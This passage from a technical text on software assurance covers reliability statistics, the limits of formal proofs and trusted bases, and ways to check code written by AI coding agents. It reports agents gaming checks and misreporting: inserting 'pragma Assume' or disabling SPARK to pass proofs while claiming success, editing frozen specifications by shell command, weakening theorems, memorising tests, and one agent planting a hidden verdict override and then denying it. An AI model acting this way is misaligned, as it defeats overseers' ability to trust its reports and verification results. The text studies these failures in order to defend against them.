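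Standards do not supply the number either. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the fourth level, but it doesn't state how confident an assessor should be once a team has met them. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of the faults those objectives target. They also proposed counting how many such systems had never failed in service. Both would be useful, but experts' guesses need checking, and a system that has never failed may still contain a fault that its use hasn't triggered.

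Process evidence from human teams does not transfer easily to a coding agent. A team's earlier products are weak evidence about code with a different author, and an agent's record may have to start again when its supplier replaces the underlying model. Known detection rates for reviews and tests are based on faults that people make. An agent that misunderstands a request and writes plausible code may leave a different mix of faults, so the team would have to measure those rates again. A proof or an exhaustive check of a simple function is equally good evidence whoever wrote the code, because it examines the program itself.

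For most learned components, the more basic problem is that P is close to zero. The traffic-cone detector in the previous section missed 106 cones in testing, so it is not fault-free. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "no faults" with "a failure probability below some small limit". The limit then caps the result, because the method assumes that the failure probability may be as high as the limit. With a limit of 0.001, the bound on the probability of surviving 1,000 more demands can never exceed 0.37, even after a billion demands without a failure. Justifying a lower limit would require more evidence from other sources, such as simulation.

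They are more optimistic about a simple safety monitor that works alongside the learned component, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle approaching too quickly. In a factory or a mine, such a monitor might be simple enough to justify a high P. In city traffic, the dangerous situations are probably too complex for it.

### Conditions behind the numbers

All these results require that the tests are independent samples of real use, that the test oracle recognises every failure, and that neither the software nor its use changes afterwards. When a condition fails, the arithmetic still works but supports a weaker claim. The 2,995 tests that ruled out a failure probability above 0.001 illustrate this:

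| Broken condition | What happened | What the tests now rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | Engineers ran 599 situations five times each, and repeats always gave the same result. | Failure probabilities above 0.005 |
| Known pattern of use | No test covered kettles thick with limescale, which account for 1% of demands. | Failure probabilities above about 0.011 |
| Correct oracle | The oracle misses one failure in five, at random. | Failure probabilities above 0.00125 |
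| No change | An agent rewrote part of the controller after the tests. | Nothing, unless the team can justify using the old results |

In the limescale example, the controller might fail every time in the untested 1% of cases, which adds 0.01 to the possible failure probability. No number of further tests on clean kettles would reduce that. The effect on CBI is smaller because the prior also covers limescale, provided the evidence for P covered it. But the test provides no evidence about a fault that appears only with limescale, so the bound for the next 10,000 demands falls from 0.964 to about 0.95.

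Independence is hard to establish for software that runs continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. These hours are not separate samples, because what happens in one may depend on data left over from another. The closest thing to a sample is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and long runs hardly ever repeat exactly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts CBI to tests that may depend on each other, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result substantially.

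The prediction can be wrong even if actual use differs from the tests in only a single input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the operating records, but it occurs occasionally in the new application, and the software then stops doing its job. In another case, developers assured assessors that the software did not depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

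A random miss by the oracle, as in the table, does limited harm. If the oracle misses one kind of failure every time, as it may when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, the tests provide no evidence about that kind of failure. An oracle can also reject correct behaviour and so report failures that did not happen.

Evidence gathered before a change can still be useful afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting where adverse situations make up 9% of the total, down from 14%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, conservative confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 0.899, but further old scenarios barely help. The gain depends on having good reason to believe that the new setting is no harder, so it would not apply to a vehicle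 moved from a quiet suburb to a city centre.

### What one failure does to the claim

Suppose the controller fails once during testing. The effect depends on the method:

| Claim | With no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on p after 2,995 tests, at 95% confidence | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| Another n hours without failure, uniform prior on the failure rate | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Another 10n hours, uniform prior on the failure rate | 1/11 | 1/121 |
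| A future ten times as long as the test, CBI with P = 0.95 | 0.964 | 0 |

A test plan that allows for one failure from the start needs 4,742 tests to rule out p above 0.001, instead of 2,995. A failure changes the CBI result much more. It proves that the software has a fault, so the 0.95 probability that it has none drops to zero. Because the assessor has said nothing about how bad a fault might be, the worst case is then software that fails almost every time.

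Strigini and Povyakalo defend this reaction. When a product thought to have no critical faults suffers a failure that its design may have caused, people normally take it out of service and investigate. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can avoid the zero by stating more beliefs in advance, in particular strong confidence that the software is very reliable even if it is imperfect. These beliefs also need evidence, and they would not serve their purpose if the assessor invented them after the failure.

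Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the whole test record and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard the failure and start a new test. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a team wants 99% confidence that the software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior on p, the probability of failure on each demand, the team needs 4,602 tests if none fails, and 9,229 in total if one does. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of p, the team needs, in the worst case, 46,861 tests if none fails and 52,320 if one does.

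## What a formal proof leaves unproved

A formal proof can cover every input, while a test covers only the inputs that engineers tried. Engineers must use statistics to draw conclusions about the rest. But a proof establishes only one precisely stated property of one mathematical description of the software, and anything outside that description needs other evidence.

### One obligation and the chain around it

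Suppose the kettle's controller averages its last ten temperature readings and stores their sum in a variable that can hold numbers up to 32,767. A verification tool reads the source code and generates this proof obligation:

for all readings r₁, …, r₁₀ between 0 and 300: r₁ + … + r₁₀ ≤ 32,767

The largest possible sum is 3,000, so a theorem prover can easily prove the statement. Engineers call this discharging the obligation. The sum never overflows as long as each reading stays between 0 and 300. If the sensor could deliver raw values up to 4,000, the sum could reach 40,000 and the proof would fail.

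This proof has nothing to do with whether the heater switches off at the right time. For that, the team must also specify that the output is "off" whenever the average is at least 150 °C. The tool can then generate obligations for this requirement too, but the finished proof still covers only one of the steps between what people want and what the kettle does:

| Step | Possible failure | Does the proof rule it out? |
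|---|---|---|
| Intent to specification | The specification requires "off" at 150 °C, but the plastic base softens at 130 °C. | No |
| Specification to source code | The code compares the average with 160 instead of 150. | Yes |
| Source code to machine code | The compiler translates the comparison wrongly. | No |
| Machine code to environment | Limescale makes the sensor report too low a temperature. | No |

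The softening plastic is an example of a specification gap, a difference between what people need and what the specification requires. The specification, the compiler and the sensor belong to the trusted base, the things that the proof does not check but that must be right for the kettle to be safe.

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, gives an example of a specification gap. He had ChatGPT generate a program for bank transfers and prove that transfers never change the total amount of money. The proof is that a transfer subtracts an amount f from one account and adds f to another, so the two changes cancel. When the AI rewrote the specification in a formal notation, it left out the condition that the paying account must belong to the paying user. The proof still worked, because stealing money also leaves the total unchanged. Farchi noticed the omission only when he reviewed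 the specification.

The written proof also assumes that the two accounts differ, which the specification does not require. Read literally, the specification's definition of the new balances would destroy money whenever someone transferred it from an account to itself. A proof tool would probably have rejected the step that makes this assumption. Farchi also states that nobody proved that the Python program follows the specification, so his proof does not cover the second row of the table.

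Researchers were recording a proof's dependencies in safety cases before coding agents existed. In *Constructing a Safety Case for Automatically Generated Code from Formal Program Verification Information* (2008), Basir, Denney and Fischer derived safety cases from proofs about code produced by AutoFilter, a NASA program generator. The argument followed the verification tool's path through the code and listed the assumptions behind the proofs.

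### Security software that agents wrote and proved

*The Prover Is the Judge*, published in July 2026, describes how Tobias Philipp, at the German security company secunet, had coding agents write cryptographic software in SPARK. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada that the tool GNATprove can analyse. An agent received a description or a published standard, wrote tests, specifications and code, and then corrected whatever GNATprove rejected. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

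GNATprove discharged all 49,280 obligations, of which 5,039 belong to a hash map that was written by hand. The strength of the guarantee varies greatly between modules:

| Module | Obligations | Strongest property proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | Functional correctness for the hash functions, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange; mostly absence of run-time errors for the rest |
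| Hash map | 5,039 | Functional correctness |
| TLS 1.3 and messaging client | 3,496 | Absence of run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 2,696 | Functional correctness for reading certificates; absence of run-time errors for signatures |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 2,039 | Absence of run-time errors |
| SSH, for remote login | 1,190 | Absence of run-time errors |

Functional correctness means that the code computes what a mathematical model prescribes. Absence of run-time errors means only that numbers don't overflow, the program doesn't read outside its arrays, and it never uses a variable before setting it. An encryption routine that always returned zero could be proved free of run-time errors. The total of 49,280 therefore does not indicate how much of the software is functionally correct.

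FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers, comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. This mistake causes no overflow, so GNATprove still discharged every obligation. The official test values for the smallest size also matched, and only those for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

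The other defect was in SSH, where both computers derive their encryption keys from a formula in a public standard. The agent swapped two of its parts:

Standard: key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session identifier)

Agent: key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session identifier)

Here ‖ means joining data end to end, K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that differs for each key. The connection appeared to open normally because that stage depends on H but not on the derived keys. Then OpenSSH, an independent program on the other end, could not read the first encrypted packet. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error, which is one reason tests should not come only from the code's author.

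A proof could have caught the swap if the specification had contained the formula. But the agent wrote the specifications too, and might have made the same swap there. The human reviewer was responsible for comparing the specification with the standard.

The agent also cheated when it could not prove some obligations for ML-KEM, another key-agreement method. It inserted "pragma Assume", which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. After the supervisor noticed, a new instruction prohibited the practice. The agent later switched SPARK off in many places, which excluded whole pieces of code from proof. An automatic ban would not work because code that uses the network has to be outside SPARK, so the project still relies on instructions and human review.

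*The Prover Is the Judge* lists what the proofs take on trust:

- the match between each specification and its standard
- the absence of leaks through timing, which other tools tested but nobody proved
- the random number source and network code outside SPARK
- the compiler
- the proof tools, their dependencies, the test values and the tests that the agent wrote

With this approach, FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer who had built something similar. This is a single comparison, and the proof covered only run-time errors.

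### Certificates for the solver's answers

GNATprove and similar verifiers pass their proof obligations to solvers, which are large programs that search for counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample that a solver finds, but a result of "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, comes with nothing to inspect. A bug in the solver can therefore make a false statement look proved.

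Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, published in November, addresses this by requiring a certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer. Take four conditions on two true-or-false variables:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

A certificate that the four conditions contradict each other needs two steps. The first concludes that x is true and cites conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, one would require y to be true and the other would require it to be false. The second cites this result with conditions 3 and 4, which require y to be both true and false when x is true. A checker only has to follow these steps, without searching, so it can be small enough to be proved correct itself.

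Agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the checkers, two for most certificate formats. One comes from a specification and proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small core checks every theorem. The other is a faster Rust program, which the verifier Verus checked against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. A human reviewed the specification and its copy, about 2,500 lines each, but none of the 87,245 lines of Rust in the fast checkers.

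Two measures protect this division of labour. The specifications are frozen after review, and the software environment blocks changes by the agents that implement them. Each component also has a trust manifest, which lists everything its proofs assume and why. The manifest names every bypass in a proof, every unverified program that reads input or prints a verdict, and every tool whose output nobody checks. Another tool compares the bypasses in the code with the manifest and reports failure if they differ. One entry, for example, records that 87 obligations in Verus's standard library still depend on the solver z3 alone.

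The checkers certified z3's answers to all 3,726 queries that arose when Verus verified 20 Rust packages. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates. The other 16 queries involved bit-level arithmetic, which only one checker supports. Three of the packages were the checkers, and the rest were small examples, some of which an agent had written to find out what the certificate format needed to cover. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't predict how well the method would work on other people's code.

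Distrusting the solvers turned out to be justified. Philipp reports defects in three proof checkers and five solvers:

- The checker drat-trim interpreted the number −010 as −8, because it took the leading zero for a sign of base-eight notation. It then accepted a proof that two compatible conditions contradict each other.
- A related checker accepted a final step that gave no reasons at all.
- The solver z3 answered "unsatisfiable" to a question about finite sets that has a solution.
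- The solver Sundance ignored commands that cancel earlier conditions. Its proof was valid, but for a different problem from the one in the input.

None of the solver defects affected the 3,726 queries, but a checker that examines only the proof would miss the Sundance defect. Checkers can also miss bugs earlier in the chain. Philipp knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic, each of which lets a programmer prove a false statement. In these cases the solver's result is correct for the query it receives and the checkers accept a valid certificate, but Verus generated the wrong query.

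Philipp's project also validated the last stage of that translation, using a formal description of Verus's intermediate language. Four of six independent reviews of the description found errors, although the agents' own validation tool reported complete success every time. In one case, two programs read the same specially written symbol differently, so a false result could pass both programs' checks.

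### Attacks on the verification process

Philipp then planted defects to find out whether the project's safeguards would stop them. The plan had been to let agents attack freely, but their safety training led them to refuse or stop, so the main test used a fixed list:

| Planted defect | Number | Passed at first | Passed after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | – |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
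| Hidden bypass in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict from trusted output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Error in the translation to solver queries | 39 | 0 | – |

The verified checkers and the translation validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the ordinary software around them let 14 of 17 through. For example, agents could not change a frozen specification with the editing tool, but they could with a shell command. The last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because Philipp retested the fixes with the same defects that had prompted them. The safeguards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

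Before it stopped, one attacking agent changed the function that prints the verdict so that a hidden setting could make a rejected proof appear as verified. The agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

Another kind of attack would satisfy the specification. The theorem about the basic checker guarantees that it never accepts a false certificate, but does not require it to accept true ones, so a checker that secretly rejected true certificates on certain days would still satisfy the theorem. Philipp did not build such a checker, but points out that only a person reviewing the specification could prevent this attack.

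### Comparing trusted bases

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) verifies code from SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses, along with experimental additions. Aeneas translates the Rust code into definitions for the proof assistant Lean. Agents write proofs that these definitions match the published standards, and Lean's small core checks the proofs. The project covers 16,680 lines of Rust and includes about 237,000 lines of Lean.

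An existing FrodoKEM program had a function for comparing two lists of numbers, which should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. It combined all the differences into one number d between 0 and 65,535, subtracted 1, divided by 256 and rounded down. For equal lists, d is 0, so the subtraction wraps around to a huge number and the lowest byte of the result is 255. But if d is 65,535, the result is 65,534 / 256, which also rounds down to 255. Very different lists could therefore count as equal. Dividing by 65,536 instead fixes the function, and a proof in Lean then showed that the corrected version works for all lists of equal length. That theorem rules out the original fault, but a proof of the absence of run-time errors would not have ruled it out.

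The three projects take different things on trust:

| | SPARK collection | Certificate checkers | SymCrypt in Rust and Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | An agent wrote it and a person reviewed it | Agents wrote it, and agents and a person reviewed it before the freeze | People and agents transcribed it from the standard, then reviewed and tested it |
| Translation into logic | GNATprove | Most of Verus's translation | Charon and Aeneas |
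| Checking of proofs | Mainly solvers | Isabelle's core, and verified checkers for solver answers | Lean's core and two compiled proof procedures |
| Compiler | Ada compiler | Rust and Standard ML compilers | Rust compiler |
| Hand-made models or unverified parts | Random numbers and network code | Some input readers, and output code | Some library functions and processor instructions |
| Leaks through timing | Tests, no proof | Outside the theorems | Tests and analysis of compiled code, no proof |

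Lean's small core makes the third project's proofs easier to trust than a solver's bare answer, but it doesn't help if Aeneas translates the Rust code incorrectly. The proofs also rely on stand-ins for the special processor instructions that fast cryptographic code uses, because the behaviour of these instructions is not defined in the proof tools. Ho and colleagues wrote 133 stand-ins, of which 122 are ordinary Rust code that follows the manufacturer's manual and 11 are axioms. The proofs cover programs that call the stand-ins, but the programs that ship call the real instructions. Tests on real processors compared the stand-ins that have code with the instructions they replace.

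Ho and colleagues also found that agents still try to cheat by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the statement they are meant to prove. Agents are therefore not allowed to edit specifications, axioms or program code while they work on proofs, and people review the final theorems.

Other Lean projects assume more. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs about systems that let one computer convince another that it ran a program correctly. One such system, OpenVM, splits its checks into groups, one for each type of processor instruction. Its Lean proofs show that the groups describe the instructions correctly but assume that the mechanism connecting them is sound. Kolozyan and colleagues divide the trusted base into two parts, one that comes from how engineers modelled the system and one that comes from the proof tools. They think projects more easily under-report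 the second part, which includes the theorem statement, because a proof assistant will accept a correct proof of a useless theorem.

### Useless theorems and unclear boundaries

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found useless theorems while building FORGE, a system that verifies Java code from a language model. FORGE translates the Java into models for three verification tools and returns any failures to the language model as instructions for the next attempt. Early versions of its templates generated obligations such as "true is true", which every tool accepts. Without a correction, the first draft of each program would have counted as a success. The researchers rewrote the templates and added an audit for empty obligations.

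Wei and colleagues then tested FORGE on controllers for two robots and an underwater vehicle. All 15 runs with full feedback produced verified code within three attempts, whereas none of 30 first drafts passed. When the researchers withheld the verifiers' results but kept the other checks, all 15 runs ended with code that failed at least one verifier. So the feedback helps the language model produce code whose models pass. FORGE always translates the same Java code into the same model, but the researchers have no proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning, and they want engineers to review FORGE's evidence before relying on it.

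Users can also be misled about which code a proof covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries associated with formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a missing step in an algorithm.

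In February 2026, Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, explained its approach in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan stated that the proofs covered only some modules and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He also recalled that the developers of an older library, HACL*, had twice found errors in specifications during nine years of use. Kobeissi's list, last revised in June, challenges the claim that the verified code had no known bugs, but supports the general pattern that most bugs lie outside the proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) shows that someone could exploit gaps in the translation tool for libcrux to write insecure code that appears verified. The paper's five examples compile, pass functional tests and go through the translation without a warning.

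### Proofs about trained networks

Engineers can also prove statements about a neural network, since a trained network is a fixed calculation. The usual property is local robustness. Let x be one recording for the kettle that listens, written as a list of numbers, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any of them:

for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i: network(x′) = network(x)

A toy network takes two inputs, a and b, calculates the score 3 × max(0, a − b) − 1, and answers "empty" if the score is positive. For a recording with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.8. If each input may change by up to 0.1, a − b is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the score is at least 0.2, so the answer is provably "empty" for every such change. If each input may change by up to 0.2, a − b can fall to 0.2 and the score to −0.4, so the property that the answer is always "empty" is false.

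For a larger network, a tool can compute such ranges layer by layer. The ranges tend to grow to include values the network cannot produce, because the calculation ignores how the values depend on one another. A failed proof may therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the ranges are too loose. More exact methods can determine which, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

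A successful robustness proof shows that the network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, but that answer may be wrong. If the network classifies a recording of an empty kettle as "not empty", the proof would show that it misclassifies all slightly different versions too. The proof also covers only small changes to one recording. Limescale or an echo may change many of the numbers in the recording by more than ε, even though a person would still hear an empty kettle.

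Researchers often report the share of test recordings for which the network is both correct and provably robust. That share is still a test result, and the proofs do not show that the recordings are representative of conditions in customers' kitchens.

Proofs about neural networks also depend on a trusted base. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed a network's answer even though a verification tool had declared the network robust around them. The tool had treated the calculations as exact, but computers round the results.

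Some networks allow more useful proofs. If a network controls the kettle using only the temperature, engineers can specify that it must output "off" at every temperature from 150 °C to 300 °C, and try to prove that it does. The listening kettle has no comparable specification.

### What to enter in the assurance case

A case that cites a proof needs four entries to make it usable as evidence. For the SSH software in the SPARK collection, they could look like this:

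| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact property | For all inputs that meet the stated preconditions, this version of the code has no overflow, no access outside an array and no use of a variable before it is set. |
| Trusted base | GNATprove and its solvers, the Ada compiler, and the written contracts for the random number source and network code |
| Bypasses | Every "pragma Assume" and every place where SPARK is switched off, each with a reason and a reviewer |
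| Properties never specified | Correct derivation of keys, secrecy of messages, proof of the other computer's identity, and constant running time |

Recording the exact property proved keeps a team from claiming too much in the assurance case. "Formally verified SSH" could refer to almost any property, while the entry above supports a claim about run-time errors but none about security. In a statistical argument, the team can likewise use the proof to justify near certainty that the code contains no overflow, but not to raise its estimate of the probability that the code derives the right keys.

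Each item in the trusted base is a side-claim, so it needs its own evidence or must be openly marked as an assumption. Philipp's trust manifests could automatically supply much of the trusted-base entry and the list of bypasses. A tool should produce that list from the code, because the agents in both of his projects sometimes reported success when they had not succeeded.

A team can never list every property that nobody specified, but it can find many of them by going through the standard one requirement at a time and writing down which obligation covers each. With that record, the reviewer would have noticed, before anyone connected the program to OpenSSH, that no obligation covered the formula for SSH keys.

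## Evidence for code written by AI agents

A coding agent usually delivers its program with tests that it also wrote, and reports that they all pass. An assurance case can cite those tests, but they are much weaker evidence than tests from an independent source.

### Why an agent's own passing tests are weak evidence

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe three ways in which an agent's tests can pass and still mislead. One is that the tests become the target. An agent typically keeps changing its program until every visible test passes, and a wrong program can meet that condition too. If the kettle's controller has only three tests, a program that merely stores the three expected answers will pass. Sion and April cite an experiment in which leading agents passed the tests they could see but failed hidden tests that combined several features. Some of the programs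 had memorised the test inputs. They measure this problem as the evaluation gap:

evaluation gap = P(program passes the visible tests) − P(program passes the hidden tests)

The program and its tests can also share a misreading of the specification. Suppose the specification requires the heater to switch off "at 150 degrees" and the agent assumes Fahrenheit. The program switches the heater off at about 66 °C and the tests expect this, so they pass even though the kettle never boils. Having a second agent write the tests would help only if it worked from the specification. If it read the first agent's code or notes, it would probably adopt the same assumption.

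Even an agent that understands the specification perfectly may test only part of it. The code for the untested part may be correct, but the test results don't show this. If another agent later breaks that code, all the tests will still pass.

### Qualified code generators in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers have long used programs that write code. An engineer draws the control logic as a diagram, and a code generator turns the diagram into source code. Somebody normally has to review that code against the diagram. The manufacturer can skip the review if it has qualified the generator, which means showing the regulator enough evidence about the tool to justify relying on its output.

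According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires. Compilers usually don't need qualification, because tests of the finished software also check what the compiler produced.

Qualification has five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how critical the software is, from A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to D. The US aviation regulator lists the levels in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017):

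| What the tool could do wrong | Software A | Software B | Software C | Software D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, as a code generator could | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, in all other cases | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A tool has to meet 76 objectives at level 1, the strictest, and 14 at level 5. Taft, Richa and Toom, in *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator*, estimate that traditional verification of a 100,000-line generator at level 1 might cost about five million dollars. This verification guarantees that the generated code matches the diagram, with nothing left out or added. For example, a "gain" block multiplies a signal by a constant, so testers can check that the code multiplies the right signal by the right constant. A cheaper alternative is to run a separate tool that compares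 each generated program with its diagram. That tool needs to meet only level 4, because it can miss an error but can't insert one.

A coding agent could hardly meet the condition that nothing is added, because its input is ordinary language, which leaves many details for the agent to fill in. It may also write different programs for the same request. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, concludes that probabilistic tools don't fit current qualification processes and that a person has to stay involved until the standard changes.

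In a conference paper, the European aviation regulator (EASA, 2026) writes that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on an output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For a team that uses coding agents, this means the evidence has to come from checking each program.

### Separating the builder from the verifier

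Sion and April propose a way to organise that checking. They start from four things: what people need (R), the specification (S), the assumptions about the environment (W) and the program (P). With ⊨ for "guarantees", development has succeeded if:

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

Four gaps can open between what people need and what happens in use:

| Gap | Between | Kettle example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
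| Requirement | Needs and specification | The specification never mentions scalding. | A person approves what the team must demonstrate. |
| Conformance | Specification and program | The code uses Fahrenheit. | A verifier checks the program. |
| Evaluation | Visible tests and specification | No visible test uses a temperature near 150 °C. | The verifier keeps its tests hidden from the builder. |
| Model | Assumed and real environment | Customers' kettles have limescale. | The team learns from incidents after release. |

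In the framework, a builder writes the program, a verifier produces evidence about it, and a person decides whether the evidence is enough. The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence. When the verifier finds a fault, it sends the builder the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee that the program violated. It doesn't send the test itself, because the builder could then write code just to pass it. The verifier also doesn't repair faults, because it would then be checking its own work.

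Standards for critical software already require verifiers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of builders. Sion and April adapt these requirements to AI agents. The verifier must not see the builder's conversation, notes or tests. The process that runs the builder must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. The verifier must not have a goal that depends on the builder's success, such as releasing the software.

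The second condition shaped a tool that Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues piloted for two weeks with nine developers at the car supplier AUMOVIO (*Generation and Verification*, 2026). Most coding agents decide when to run a check, but this tool let developers start the "verify" function at any time, including on code they had written themselves. "Verify" became the most-used function in the pilot. The checks matched simple text patterns, and generated C code scored better on them than the engineers' own production code. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the checkers' scoring criteria, not to better quality.

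### A contract, two phases and a report

Before any code exists, a person approves what Sion and April call a Verification Contract. It breaks each requirement into guarantees that a test could refute, and states what evidence each one needs. One of their examples is a service that stores documents, where users may read only the documents they own:

- **Guarantees:** Nobody gets a document without logging in. No request by one user returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search or an export. The service rejects expired logins and never returns deleted documents.
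- **Evidence:** Tests that run long sequences of requests, tests with random document numbers, and a demonstration that the tests notice when somebody deliberately breaks an access check.
- **Open question:** May an administrator read everything?

The guarantees serve as the claims in an assurance case. Because the contract is fixed in advance, the builder can't adjust the claims to fit what it has built. The contract also grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code, so a person has a better chance of reading all of it. An agent may write the first draft, but Sion and April concede that nobody has solved how to derive such a contract from a specification without inventing requirements.

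Verification then has two phases. In Phase A, the verifier sees the specification, the contract and the program's public interface, but not its code, and writes tests to check whether the program does what the specification requires. These tests are frozen before Phase B begins. In Phase B, the verifier reads the code and adds tests for weak spots, to check whether the evidence would have revealed a fault in this particular program.

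*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) also supports writing tests from the specification. It compares two prompts that differ in a single line. One lists the rules in the specification and asks for one test per rule. The paper judges the repaired programs by a hand-written test suite that no model sees, and concludes that grounding tests in the specification makes them more effective. Such tests target invalid inputs and unusual cases, which models tend to forget.

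At the end, the verifier gives each requirement one of four statuses. Entries for a service that also handles payments could look like this:

| Status | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verified | Users can read only their own documents. The tests noticed every broken access check. |
| Partially verified | Deleted documents disappear from lists and searches. Nobody tested exports. |
| Violated | Retrying a payment must not charge twice, but a retry after a timeout created two transactions. |
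| Not verified | The test environment can't simulate simultaneous retries on several servers. |

The report also describes how strong the evidence is, but doesn't combine everything into one score, because Sion and April see no empirical basis for doing so. In an assurance case, a violated guarantee would be a defeater that turned out to be true, and an unverified one would be a claim that needs support. Assurance 2.0 has no value for "partially verified", so the person writing the case would have to split that claim and leave the part about exports open.

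### Mutation testing

To find out whether tests would notice a fault, engineers can put faults into the program on purpose. Each altered copy is a mutant. If at least one test fails on the mutant, the tests have "killed" it, and otherwise it survives. The mutation score is:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the kettle's controller works in whole degrees and switches the heater off if the temperature is at least 150 °C. Two tests check that the heater is on at 20 °C and off at 200 °C, and an engineer is considering a third at 150 °C:

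| Mutant | Test at 20 °C | Test at 200 °C | Test at 150 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off above 150 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Off at 160 or more | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Off below 150 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Always off | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The first two tests run every line of the rule and produce both outcomes, so a coverage report would show full line and branch coverage, but their mutation score is only 50%. The third test raises it to 100%. Another mutant, "off at 140 or more", would still survive all three tests, so the score also depends on the choice of mutants. "Off above 149" is an equivalent mutant, which doesn't count toward the score because it behaves exactly like the original in whole degrees and no test can kill it.

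A high mutation score doesn't show that the original program is right. If the agent confused Fahrenheit with Celsius in both the code and the tests, tests at 149 and 150 °F would still kill all of these mutants.

Agents turn out to be worse at writing sensitive tests than at writing programs. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications and had them write complete test suites. There were 74 mutants per application on average, each breaking a single requirement. In a separate task, the agents wrote programs from the same specifications:

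| Model | Mutants killed by its tests | Its tests that accept the correct program | Reference tests passed by its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

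The agents had mostly understood the specifications, since their programs worked and their tests were mostly valid, but they didn't test enough. In one application, a command had to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one path, so it did not detect the mutant. Sol's test suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites. Raising its reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5%. Giving agents a working copy of the application made no difference.

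These mutants are unusually hard to catch. For 73% of them, exactly one reference test detects the fault, and a typical application has 679 reference tests. A score of 55% therefore doesn't mean that the tests would miss 45% of ordinary bugs.

### An experiment with 46 planted faults

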